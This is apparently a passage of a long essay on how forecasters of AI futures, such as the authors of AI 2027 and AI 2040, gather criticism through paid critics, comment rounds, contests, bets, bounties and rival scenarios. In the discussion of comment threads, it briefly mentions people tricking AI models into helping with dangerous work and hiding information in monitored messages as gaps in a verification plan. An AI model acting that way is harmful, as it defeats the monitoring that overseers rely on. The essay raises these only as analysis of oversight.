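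The AI Futures Project presents the plan both as what should happen and as "plausible enough to aim for". In reply to Ngo, Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement is useful to someone who wants to check a particular step, but it doesn't help the many people who will only hear the title and a summary. Zvi also reports that the authors would prefer a slower handover. If so, the event that gives *AI 2040* its name is a compromise, and Ngo is right that readers could easily mistake it for an ideal.

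Alexander offers another defence of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten and attributes it to Kokotajlo. The plan is supposed to be a floor, so that when politicians propose something else, voters can ask whether it would turn out as well. Ngo fears that it will work as a ceiling, with people dismissing anything slower or more democratic as unrealistic because even the safety advocates did not ask for it. A sentence near the top saying that the authors would prefer a slower handover, if they could get one, would help prevent that.

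Ngo also advised the authors to remove every date after the deal takes effect. The pace from then on would depend on things nobody can predict well, such as how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for. He worries that many people will remember only a single sentence, in which the group recommends giving AIs power by 2040. The authors kept the dates. Zvi agrees with them because he thinks a story like this needs dates and critics would mock one without them.

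Part of Zvi's reply addresses a stronger proposal than Ngo's. Ngo's would have kept the dates up to the deal, including the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal. But the later dates are useful to critics. For example, the objection about the 2032 election and the citizen's dividend depends on them. The authors could have kept these dates in the text and removed 2040 from the title. The confusion over the title of *AI 2027* was a good reason to do so.

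### The race with China

Ngo's second criticism is that Plan A puts too much weight on rivalry between the United States and China and too little on politics inside each country.

1. Well before superintelligence, AI will cause serious political disruption in both countries. American Republicans fear a repeat of social media censorship, and Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs. Chinese leaders could use AI for surveillance, but their citizens could also use it to express discontent.
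2. Leaders will care more about these threats at home than about the global balance of power, so they will be cautious about AI.
3. Describing the situation as a race makes cooperation seem naive, which makes a race more likely.
4. A treaty would therefore be sturdier if it grew out of regulation that each country already had. A deal imposed from the top could also become a way to consolidate power at home.

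Ngo compares Plan A's authors with the mathematician John von Neumann, who he says advocated a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Ngo thinks that von Neumann trusted abstract game theory too much, and that the two superpowers muddled through without the war he had advocated. Ngo argues that a plan should not take a disastrous race between the United States and China for granted, though he does not claim that they will avoid one.

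The second step is the weakest. Ngo points out that conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam shook the United States at the height of the Cold War. He adds that the country raced hardest in space, a fairly isolated field that did not require reorganising society. A commenter questioned whether Vietnam counts as a domestic issue, since it was also a war against communism abroad. The space race is also an awkward example because a few companies build the most advanced AI, so a country might race in AI, as it did in space, while its people fought about other issues.

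According to Zvi, Larsen replied that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so the scenario has to acknowledge it. Zvi adds that without the distrust between the two countries, most readers would dismiss the story as unrealistic. This is a reasonable answer about persuasion, since a plan written for officials has to start from what they believe. But Ngo knows that officials talk this way, and his third step is that influential scenarios help to keep them doing so. If anything, Larsen's reply gives that worry some support.

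Kokotajlo has largely conceded on the fourth step, since he now wishes the scenario had put domestic regulation first. The scenario includes a "Domestic-first Plan A", but Ngo complains that it is only an aside. Moving it into the main story would have kept the treaty and its inspections, while giving American officials rules and experience to bring to the negotiations. The plan would also have depended less on whether Ngo is right about the race, since domestic rules are useful either way.

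### A sharp takeoff

The third criticism matters most for Plan A because it concerns an essential assumption. Ngo argues that Plan A accepts the idea of a sharp takeoff too uncritically. AI's measured abilities have grown extraordinarily fast, but he finds its effects on the world underwhelming by comparison, apart from the revenues of AI companies. He expects that people shown today's test scores ten or twenty years ago would have imagined a transformed world, perhaps one in which AIs held great political power or had at least destroyed large numbers of office jobs. Anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI's power should therefore explain why abilities and effects won't diverge again over the next decade.

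He offers several possible reasons for the gap. AIs may rely on memorisation more than people do, which would make test scores exaggerate how well they will handle unfamiliar work. Slow steps in deploying AI may hold everything else back. He favours a third explanation, that clever individuals can fail to make progress together. He says that decades of work by talented psychology researchers have not produced a robust understanding of the mind, and great numbers of capable AIs might fail in the same way. Ngo's median expectation is that in 10–20 years, control over AI will matter about as much geopolitically as control over the American or Chinese military does now.

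Kokotajlo said he was generally sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms but objected strongly to the word "uncritically". He has published detailed predictions since 2021, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, and considers them fairly accurate overall. He overestimated AI's powers of persuasion, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and AI has contributed more to economic growth than either scenario predicted. He also argued that using AIs to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

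That last point counters much of Ngo's argument, because the takeoff in these scenarios begins inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt their products. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the scenario's economic growth without necessarily delaying superintelligence. Zvi, who thinks the authors are too optimistic about growth, agrees that slower growth would not change their recommendations much.

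It does not answer the explanation Ngo favours, since AI research is the kind of work in which many clever contributions might not add up to much overall progress. Kokotajlo's success in predicting the years before a takeoff is some reason to trust him about the takeoff itself, but it does not test those predictions. It would be useful to know whether AI companies' overall progress speeds up as much as their AIs' output of code and experiments does.

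Another commenter questioned the thought experiment itself. The commenter thought that if people in the past had heard that AIs could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by mid-2026, they would have predicted roughly the $100 billion that AI companies now earn from coding, and none of Ngo's dramatic changes. In that case the surprise comes mostly from tests such as mathematics competitions, which were easier for AIs than people expected. Someone replied that one system now does well on nearly all the language and vision tests of a decade ago, and that people at the time would not have called such a system narrow. The two sides disagree partly about which measurements should have predicted which changes, so each could make the disagreement more precise by naming the measurements it expects to matter over the next few years.

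### Paying a critic

Ngo warns readers that the AI Futures Project paid him to develop and write the criticism, so they should not regard it as fully unbiased. A consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on the client. Yet Ngo calls the scenario's assumptions about China harmful and recommends that readers largely ignore its timeline. The authors did not review his essay, so they could not tone it down, but outsiders cannot know whether he left something out.

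Payment may affect who gets the job more than what that person writes. A team is unlikely to pay someone for a year if they think the project is worthless, and such a person is unlikely to accept. Ngo takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously, once worked at OpenAI as Kokotajlo did, and had already discussed his criticisms with Kokotajlo in private. By contrast, Zvi quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee as finding Plan A so implausible that he was not sure where to start. Lee would have been a less convenient consultant, but he might have pressed the authors harder on why superintelligence should bring such enormous power.

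Paying a critic also gives them more time. Most critics first see a scenario when it is finished, but Ngo could object while it could still be changed. His work is therefore closer to the investment company's memo than to a few minutes of devil's advocacy in a meeting.

On a strict reading of Nemeth and colleagues, Ngo's critique might still have done little good. The closest match in their experiments to a sincere paid critic is the devil's advocate whose sincere beliefs were known, and that advocate brought no benefit. But the experimenter had asked the advocate to perform a position, while the AI Futures Project asked Ngo for his own objections, and he could have dropped any that the authors talked him out of. Nemeth thinks role-playing fails because people can't persuade an actor, which does not apply to Ngo. The danger would be greater if a team hired a critic to oppose everything, because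 the authors could then attribute any objection to the job.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, give some reason to combine real disagreement with a formal dissenting role. Groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Members began with different preferences in some groups and the same preference in others, and some groups had a member play devil's advocate. The tendency to stick with a losing choice, or put more money into it, fell in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. That tendency is a plausible risk for authors who have spent a year on a plan. The match with Ngo is imperfect because the experiment did not test a hired outsider.

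The Catholic Church abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. In Spirituality & Health, Nemeth suspects that Hitchens improved the scrutiny anyway, but outsiders can't check this.

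The same difficulty applies to *AI 2040*. Ngo's essay sets out the disagreements that remained at the end of the year, but it does not list the points the authors acted on, which would be the best evidence of whether hiring him improved the scenario. The authors could publish a supplement listing each of these objections, its date and the change they made in response.

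## Comment rounds, contests and bets

The AI Futures Project got detailed objections from one critic when it hired Ngo. A comment round instead gathers objections from many people by opening a draft or published scenario to criticism for a limited time. The authors can choose the reviewers (a closed round) or let anyone take part (an open round). Some organisers also offer prizes, bounties for errors, or bets.

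### Until the criticism subsides

The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) used a very simple four-step method. AI Impacts, the group behind it, researches how AI might develop. It wanted short, concrete histories of the future, partly to check whether anyone could turn abstract claims about AI, especially predictions of extinction and proposals for safety, into a believable story.

1. Write a draft, with no particular system for choosing which future to describe.
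2. Ask for comments on its realism.
3. Change the draft in response.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until "realism critiques subside".

Kokotajlo and Katja Grace ran a workshop on this pattern in June 2021, nearly four years before *AI 2027*. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gave two examples of the comments he wanted. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and the other asked why and how twenty nations would promise one another not to build agent AI. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views, and people who didn't want to write could come just to criticise. Both sample comments would also apply to Plan A, whose readers asked about a government takeover and about the deal with China.

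*What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote for the workshop, is the strongest example in the method's favor. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But one success isn't enough to tell how much the comments helped and how much was due to the forecaster's skill.

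The method's weak point is its rule of stopping when criticism subsides. Criticism may subside because the draft has become realistic, but also because the reviewers are tired of reading it or the author has removed everything that surprised those particular people. A mistaken belief that the reviewers share with the author can survive any number of rounds.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others. Twenty reviewers would all miss it 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a hundred would almost never all miss it. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw comes from a belief everyone in the reviewers' circle holds, in which case none of them will notice it. Twenty reviewers would then all miss it 39% of the time, and a hundred would still all miss it 30% of the time. If one outsider joins the original twenty and has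 a 50% chance of noticing a flaw of the shared kind, the figure falls from 39% to 23%, a larger drop than eighty more insiders would produce.

A team that uses the loop should therefore bring in new readers on each pass. It could also publish any remaining objections when it stops, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether critics stopped objecting or the team just stopped making changes.

### Two groups of reviewers

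Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the people who commented on drafts of *AI 2027* included dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side. AI Futures Project's *About Us* names nearly eighty reviewers. Many work on AI safety, but some disagree sharply with the scenario. Besides Gary Marcus and Ngo, the list includes Steve Newman, who later published an essay arguing that bottlenecks would prevent the scenario's fast takeoff. The list therefore shows who read a draft, but not whether the authors satisfied them.

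The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) asked fewer people more specific questions about its five stories. It recruited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, excluding people with direct industry ties to keep out commercial interests. Kokotajlo and Lifland were members. The group received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November. Some members who missed those sessions sent comments as late as April 2025. CFG asked biosecurity experts about AI-designed biological weapons and regional specialists about China's progress. Its staff also met regularly with other scenario writers in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, where members criticised one another's work.

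CFG says that one change it made in response to feedback was to add a second ending to its arms-race story. In the first version, competition between state-backed projects led to acute conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that the countries might act in a more measured way and settle into a long rivalry. The addition was worthwhile because a policy that suits a long rivalry may be useless in a war.

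The two groups of reviewers shared members, and CFG used the computing projections behind *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own. CFG's stories start with the computing power of the largest training run growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year, which it notes is consistent with the 3.4 in *AI 2027*. The two estimates are not independent, though a reader who sees them agree might assume they are. The AI Scenarios Network carries a similar risk. Its members know better than most people what goes wrong in a scenario, but the more they read one another's drafts, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

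More than a hundred people reviewed the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, but it was still published with serious faults. The pseudonymous blogger titotal and a LessWrong user, Peter Johnson, later showed that one version of the forecast gave early dates almost regardless of where it started. A reader on LessWrong asked the AI Futures Project whether its reviewers had caught this problem. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing what the two critics found moved that version's median date for a superhuman coder (an AI that programs better than the best human engineers) from August 2027 to November 2029.

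Kokotajlo and colleagues say they made that version late in the process, as a simpler alternative to their main forecast, so early reviewers would not have seen it. CFG also made a late change, giving its takeoff story a new ending after strong open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek appeared. It admits that events from that period went into the stories without structured outside feedback. A short second round of comments, limited to what had changed since the first, would have helped in both cases.

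### A request for a citation

Authors also have to keep track of what their reviewers tell them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by quietly spoiling a training run or by bombing a data centre. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is a similar idea, but *AI 2040* did not mention MAIM when it was published.

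Hendrycks complained in the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement that the scenario cited other proposals but left out this citation, which he had asked the group for before the launch. He called the omission "a bewildering unforced error" and said it would count as plagiarism in any other context. One author apologised for an oversight and promised to add a footnote.

Plagiarism is a strong word for this, since Plan A adds something of its own. MAIM holds that rivals can already sabotage one another's projects, whereas Plan A has the two governments deliberately place data centres within each other's reach. But Hendrycks was right that readers needed the reference. Zvi describes Plan A's deterrent as a version of MAIM, and the older proposal and the arguments about it are the place to start for anyone who wants to know whether such threats work.

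The missing footnote affects no step of the plan, but the case is worrying because the request was so easy to grant. The authors agreed to it as soon as they saw it in public, so they presumably lost track of it when it was raised privately, and they may have lost harder objections the same way. A promised footnote counts as an accepted objection only once it is in the text.

### A contest with the ending decided

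The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran the largest open exercise of this kind in 2022. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* asked for "plausible, aspirational" futures that include AGI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries. The institute chose 20 finalists and invited public feedback on their entries before announcing the winners.

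Entrants had to fill in a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year. They also had to write two stories about a day in somebody's life in 2045, answer a set of questions, and make a piece of art, music or video. The timeline is useful to a critic because it commits the entrant to particular events in particular years.

The ground rules, however, fixed most of the assumptions a critic would want to dispute. Every entry had to be set in 2045, with AGI having existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had to have kept an uneasy balance of power, and the world had to have avoided large wars and global disasters. The rules also excluded dystopias and required an optimistic outlook.

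Someone who thinks that AGI will probably lead to war or human extinction therefore can't use that as an objection to a particular entry, because it applies equally to all of them and the organisers have ruled it out. Each entry describes what the world might be like if things go well, so even a perfect plausibility score doesn't show how likely things are to go well. Plan A assumes much less, since it still tries to predict China's response and includes branches in which the plan fails.

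The institute set these rules because it thought that films and books about the future were overwhelmingly dystopian, and it wanted hopeful visions that might inspire real projects. It also told entrants that worldbuilding isn't prediction. Fixed premises make entries easier to compare, too, since nobody can win by choosing an easier world. But the rules left the public little room to comment on how the dangerous years went so well, which is the most important question for anyone who wants to reach such a future.

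Critics could still ask whether an entry's timeline leads to the required ending. Jackson Wagner, one of the finalists, wrote a guide to the other finalists' worlds for the Effective Altruism Forum, and two of those worlds show what such criticism might look like.

In Wagner's own World-88, governments use prediction markets, new forms of voting and AI research tools to make wiser decisions. The reforms spread because countries compete for faster economic growth, and the improved governments then coordinate to build superintelligence safely. A critic could reply that competition for growth also rewards whichever country deploys AI with the least caution. The entry would then have to explain why the competition that spreads good government early in the story doesn't work against safety later.

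In World-429, by contrast, AGI exists but people keep it "at a distance from practically impacting the world", while narrower AI systems transform everything. This satisfies the AGI rule and avoids most of its consequences. But it would take remarkably effective regulation to keep every AGI at a distance for years, against the interests of anyone who could profit from using one.

The comments under Wagner's guide contain nothing like this. In World-281, an AI designs an organism to live inside human bodies and improve their health. The entrant explained that the organism isn't really derived from a flesh-eating fungus, and another entrant joked about colonising readers' lungs. The World-281 entrant also made the most useful remark, pointing readers to an appendix that examines the entry's own proposals in a "brighter and harsher light".

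Readers of a hopeful story written for a contest have little reason to attack it, and a contestant who criticized a rival's entry might look spiteful. The contest also didn't require entrants to revise their work after the feedback, so a critic could not expect to improve anything. The institute could have asked each finalist to answer the best objection to their world and had the judges score the answer.

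### Paying for arguments

The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit that promotes hopeful uses of technology, offered prize money for comments. In 2025 its Existential Hope programme published two scenarios for AI up to 2035 as starting points for "critique, iteration, and stress-testing". The forecasting site Metaculus posted questions about milestones in each scenario. According to *AI Pathways*, a $5,000 prize went to the eight people whose comments on those questions were most insightful. The competition ended in November 2025, but people can keep forecasting until 2030.

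Rewarding comments separately from forecasts was sensible. A forecast that a milestone has a 5% chance may take years to assess, but judges can assess the reasons for it straight away. The milestone questions lead critics to argue about particular steps and make them less likely to object to the whole scenario, for example by arguing that the milestones could all happen and still leave the world in a worse state than the story describes. Because Foresight says that the two futures aren't predictions, a low forecast for a milestone doesn't count against them unless the rest of the story depends on that milestone.

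The programme's next competition went back to rewarding stories. Existential Hope's *$10,000 AI Futures Challenge 2026* asked people to "imagine a future where AI has gone right" and build that world by 30 June. As in the 2022 contest, entrants had to assume a good outcome. They needed no expertise and could take a free 90-minute course. Half of the money was for the best world overall, with smaller prizes for things like visuals.

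Two earlier competitions offered to pay people to attack the organisers' premises. The Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic organisation, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI, with the largest sums for analysis that greatly shifted its probabilities. A year later Open Philanthropy ran the contest that produced Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument against AGI by 2043. Schukraft explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the funder wanted new considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest received 135 submissions, about as many as the worldbuilding contest, which had excluded those two questions from discussion.

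### Who answers the comments

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its authors invited questions and objections on LessWrong and said they would try to answer many of them. Some comments were small corrections. One reader noticed that a footnote seemed to describe space probes crossing the reachable universe in six hours. In the paper it cited, six hours is how long a star's captured energy would take to power their launch. Another reader calculated that Mongolia's whole grid supplies about 2 gigawatts, roughly twice what a single large training run uses, and concluded that the country could not host American data centres. An author answered that AI would be so big by then that it would need new power plants anyway, and that some of them could go in Mongolia.

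Open rounds also attract people who haven't read the work. A commenter who accused Plan A of doing nothing to slow research later admitted to having only skimmed it, because "there is a rhetorical advantage to replying quickly". An author had to explain that the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The exchange improved after that. The commenter wanted a ban on sharing AI research, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Someone asked what would stop both governments from secretly running a very efficient algorithm they had discovered under this arrangement. The commenter conceded that such a discovery would probably be fatal even with the ban, but defended the ban as a way to delay it.

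The authors didn't always answer the most important comments. When someone asked why the scenario spends so long on lie detectors in 2037, an author replied in full, giving a two-in-three chance that the technology would work by then and agreeing that the plan barely depends on it. A more serious objection got no answer in the thread. Plan A's standard for checking chips is 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing power. The commenter pointed out that the plan has no such figure for how often people could trick AI models into helping with dangerous work, or for how much information a cheat could hide in monitored messages. Both affect whether one side could do secret research through channels the other side is watching, which matters more to the plan than lie detectors.

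Nathan Young tried another format with Common Notes on Plan A, which Zvi describes as an attempt to extend community notes to the entire internet. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Applying that rule to a scenario would help with the problem of like-minded reviewers, because one circle's approval would not be enough. Notes also stay next to the sentence they correct, where later readers will see them, while a good comment in a long thread soon becomes hard to find.

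None of these formats requires the authors to reply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, does require it. Experts review the first draft of each report, and experts and governments review the second. The authors respond in writing to every comment, and review editors check that the authors have properly addressed the substantial ones. The IPCC publishes the comments and responses along with the report. Its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments.

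Recorded responses can be poor, and some IPCC responses are little more than "noted" or "rejected". But even from one word, the critic learns that somebody read the comment and what they decided. Hendrycks's request would have been hard to lose track of in such a system, and the question about reviewers and the timeline model would have had a public answer.

Scenario authors deal with far fewer comments, so this would take them less time than they may expect. If a hundred reviewers made ten comments each and each reply took two minutes, replying to them all would take about 33 hours. Five authors sharing the work would each spend less than a working day on it, in a project that takes a year. The authors could let reviewers stay anonymous in the published version, so that people in government or at AI companies could still speak freely.

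### Bets as criticism with a price

Critics risk little by commenting, so an author can't easily tell how confident they are. Both sides of a bet must commit to a claim, a deadline and a judge. Someone who risks an amount L to win an amount W expects to gain only if they think their chance of winning is above L / (L + W).

The AI Futures Project invited sceptics of *AI 2027* to bet against it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues announced the first two bets a few weeks after publication. Neither has come due yet.

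Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Since the stakes are equal, each side should think it has at least an even chance of winning. After titotal's and Johnson's corrections, the simpler version of the group's forecast had a median almost a year after Basch's deadline. On that model alone, the group would have less than an even chance.

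Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate, as of April 2028, than *What 2026 Looks Like*. He pays $800 if he loses and receives $100 if he wins, so he breaks even only if his chance of winning is 800/900, or about 89%. The *AI 2027* team member who wrote the announcement nevertheless called the odds "criminal" and thought the team was giving money away to Kulveit. Taken literally, that means the team member put the chance of *AI 2027* matching the earlier scenario's accuracy below about 11%.

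The comparison is a hard one for *AI 2027* because the earlier scenario did unusually well and covers only 2022 to 2026, before any takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn in *AI 2027* that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research. Kulveit could easily win the bet even if *AI 2027* were still the best available forecast of 2027. His bet is good evidence that he expects *AI 2027* to do worse than the earlier scenario, but weak evidence about how much anyone should rely on it.

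The prices of such bets can be misleading in another way. The authors win Basch's bet only if AI programs better than people do, and $100 may be worth much less to them in that world, because everyone is rich or will soon die. If they value a dollar there half as much as an ordinary dollar, they need a 67% chance of winning to break even, since 100 / (100 + 50) is two-thirds. Authors who turn down an even bet on early superintelligence may therefore think it more likely than their refusal suggests.

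Most of the bets people offered were about whether an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of AI, would happen in 2027 or 2028. The group said it could only bet on that question so many times, and asked for conditional bets of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen". If the condition fails, both sides keep their money. Conditional bets are a good way to criticise a scenario step by step, because the odds reflect how likely one step is given the steps before it, and those are the probabilities to multiply when estimating the chance of the whole scenario. They work less well for Plan A. Its authors doubt that governments will adopt it, so a bet on whether the US–China deal would last would probably end with both sides keeping their money.

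People could also bet on some steps without waiting for superintelligence. *AI 2027* predicts that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polling in 2027. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated public anger about AIs that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the poll is hard to move, and that climate change had scored 1% the month before. This prediction would have made a better bet than either of the two the group announced, because both sides accept the same public measure, it has a date, and the result doesn't depend much on an intelligence explosion, since the most frightening AIs in the scenario are kept secret.

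### Bounties and the promised prizes

The AI Futures Project also promised money to critics who didn't want to gamble. Its payments look odd beside those of the other schemes.

| Who offered the money | Amount | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | Changing the funder's basic assumptions about AI |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 in total | Hopeful worlds with AGI in 2045 |
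| Foresight Institute | $5,000 in total | The eight best commenters on its milestones |
| AI Futures Project | $100 | Finding an error |
| AI Futures Project | At least $250 | Changing the authors' minds about an important forecast |
| AI Futures Project | $2,500 | A high-quality alternative scenario |

A critic could earn ten times as much for writing a different scenario as the minimum for changing a forecast. A full scenario takes a lot of work and gives readers something to compare, which partly justifies the larger payment. But checking a numerical model also takes a lot of work, and an audit of the numbers did the most to change the group's published forecast. The authors also decide for themselves whether a critic has changed their minds. They left the bets to outside judges and could do the same with the larger bounties.

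In the AI Futures Project comment thread, Lifland, writing for himself and Kokotajlo, announced a $500 bounty for titotal's critique. He first said the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then edited the comment to say that the resulting changes might well do so. By the group's own scale, $500 is generous for finding a few errors but modest for work that helped move one model's median by more than two years.

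In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were planning to give out "thousands in prizes" for the best alternative scenarios, and named three existing stories that would have met their standard. In July 2026 the front page of *AI 2027* still described the prizes as a plan. None of the AI Futures Project's blog post titles from the weeks after the launch to December 2025 announces a winner.

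People did write such scenarios, some with the team's help. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* came out of a research fellowship with the team, and its author thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland in the acknowledgements for helping to shape it. A few months of their time was probably worth more to the author than the $2,500 prize. The team mainly offered critics outside the fellowship the prize, though, and a public list of entries with its reasons for paying or not paying would have shown what it considered a good rival scenario.

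## Rival scenarios written by opponents

Critics who write a rival scenario take the same starting point or the same evidence and describe a different course of events. Unlike a commenter, who can just say that a step looks wrong, they have to say what happens instead and what happens after that, so readers can criticise both scenarios. The AI Futures Project's largest fixed bounty was for an alternative scenario, and Alexander has said he wanted *AI 2027* to be concrete enough that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own. Taylor Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt thought the scenario was "way off" but reasoned that gloating at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count without a public prediction.

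Readers learn most from a rival scenario that changes very little, because when a critic alters ten things at once, nobody can tell which of them mattered. If a critic alters only one premise and the ending changes, that premise is an essential assumption, and both sides know what to argue about.

### Team B

In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought American intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. It proposed letting outside experts examine the agencies' secret data to see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The board helped choose three panels, together called Team B. Two studied technical questions, and the third, under Richard Pipes of Harvard, studied Soviet aims.

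Pipes's panel concluded that within ten years the Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a later history, finds that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and found it ominous that there was no intelligence about a new Soviet method of hunting submarines. Ten years after the panel's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament. The CIA was judging its own critics in this history, but that doesn't affect the bomber count.

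The board's complaint had some basis. In 1964 the official estimators expected the Soviet Union to have 400–700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. By the time Team B met, however, the error had largely reversed. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The board had chosen Team B's members to correct the earlier underestimates, and their figures overstated the pace even more. The CIA's history finds, however, that those figures had little effect on the official estimates.

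Senators who reviewed the exercise disagreed about the choice of members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concludes that the make-up of Pipes's panel "predetermined" its outcome. The technical panels did better, because they and the official analysts learned from each other. The committee also blamed the agencies, which had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous experts. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan objected that the point was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick critics of those estimates. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have included people who had doubted the "missile gap", a mistaken alarm about Soviet missiles.

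Moynihan was right that a rival team has to disagree with the original one, and Nemeth's experiments on authentic dissent support him. But his missile gap example weakens his case, because sceptics of the gap would have pushed the estimates down in 1962, just before the estimators began to predict far too few missiles. Past errors are a poor guide to the direction of the next one. A sponsor would do better to appoint two rival teams that lean in opposite directions, or to let someone with no preferred answer choose the members.

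Senator Malcolm Wallop also objected that nobody can judge the quality of competing estimates without asking which is accurate, a question the committee had declined to consider. He was right about this too, although Team B, which he was defending, fails when judged on accuracy.

### *Models of Doom*

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) went further and reran its computer model, World3. The book, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used World3 to link population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In the model's standard run, past trends continue until resources become hard to extract. Extraction then takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out factories, so industrial output falls, followed by food supplies and eventually population.

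Researchers at the University of Sussex invited two of the *Limits to Growth* authors to visit in July 1972, received their technical reports, and in 1973 published a critique that appeared abroad as *Models of Doom*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls it the most carefully argued rebuttal of the book. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) recounts that the Sussex team thought the book's model, World3, left out continuing technical progress. When they added it throughout the model, the catastrophes were postponed indefinitely.

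The international edition included a 24-page reply from the MIT team. They pointed out, a little sarcastically, that exponential growth becomes possible once you add exponential technologies. In their view, technology arrives late and in jumps, costs money, and depends on what societies decide to do. World3 already included some advances, such as birth control and better farming, and its users could switch on others, such as recycling, from whatever date they thought reasonable.

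This exchange identified the central disagreement, which was whether technical progress would come early enough without special effort. Both teams could see that the ending depended on this because they were using the same model. Other parts of the critique were less useful. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, repeats the complaint that the Sussex team tested whether World3 could run backwards in time, which the model didn't need to do.

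Neither side has clearly won. The MIT team projected a population of 7 billion by 2002, about eight years too early, while a Sussex author expected their figures to prove too low. Turner finds that data up to 2010 followed the standard run closely. But the standard run has growth until about 2015, so the match is weak evidence on whether technology can prevent the collapse. Resource depletion causes that collapse, and a low estimate of the remaining resources fits the standard run, while a high one fits a run with much more technology. The standard run shows industrial output per person falling sharply from about 2015. This did not happen, though the MIT team had warned against reading exact dates from its curves.

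The Sussex team was self-appointed and hardly neutral, but its readers could judge its work better than Team B's could, because they had access to the original book, the altered assumption and the authors' reply. Team B worked from secret data, and the public first learned of its conclusions through press leaks.

Most critics of AI scenarios also volunteer, so they have no sponsor who wants a certain answer. But people who enjoy writing AI scenarios tend to accept most of the premises. The best-known rivals to *AI 2027* all assume, at least for the sake of argument, that very capable AI will arrive within a few years.

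### A crash, a war and a protest movement

Three days after *AI 2027* came out, a writer called Yitzi posted *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, which keeps most of the technical assumptions and changes the politics. A trade war turns into a depression in 2025, and many AI companies collapse. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at the chipmaker TSMC destroy their factory to keep it from China. Replacements will take more than four years to build. Amid strong anti-AI feeling, the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain may use for itself. By the end of 2027 the world is heading into an AI winter, a long period of slow progress. Yitzi calls the story only semi-plausible and admits that much of it is horrific. The depression didn't happen, and China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026.

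Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that events like these could well happen and are part of why their median date is later than their modal one. They gave illustrative chances of 30% each for a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's story, is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

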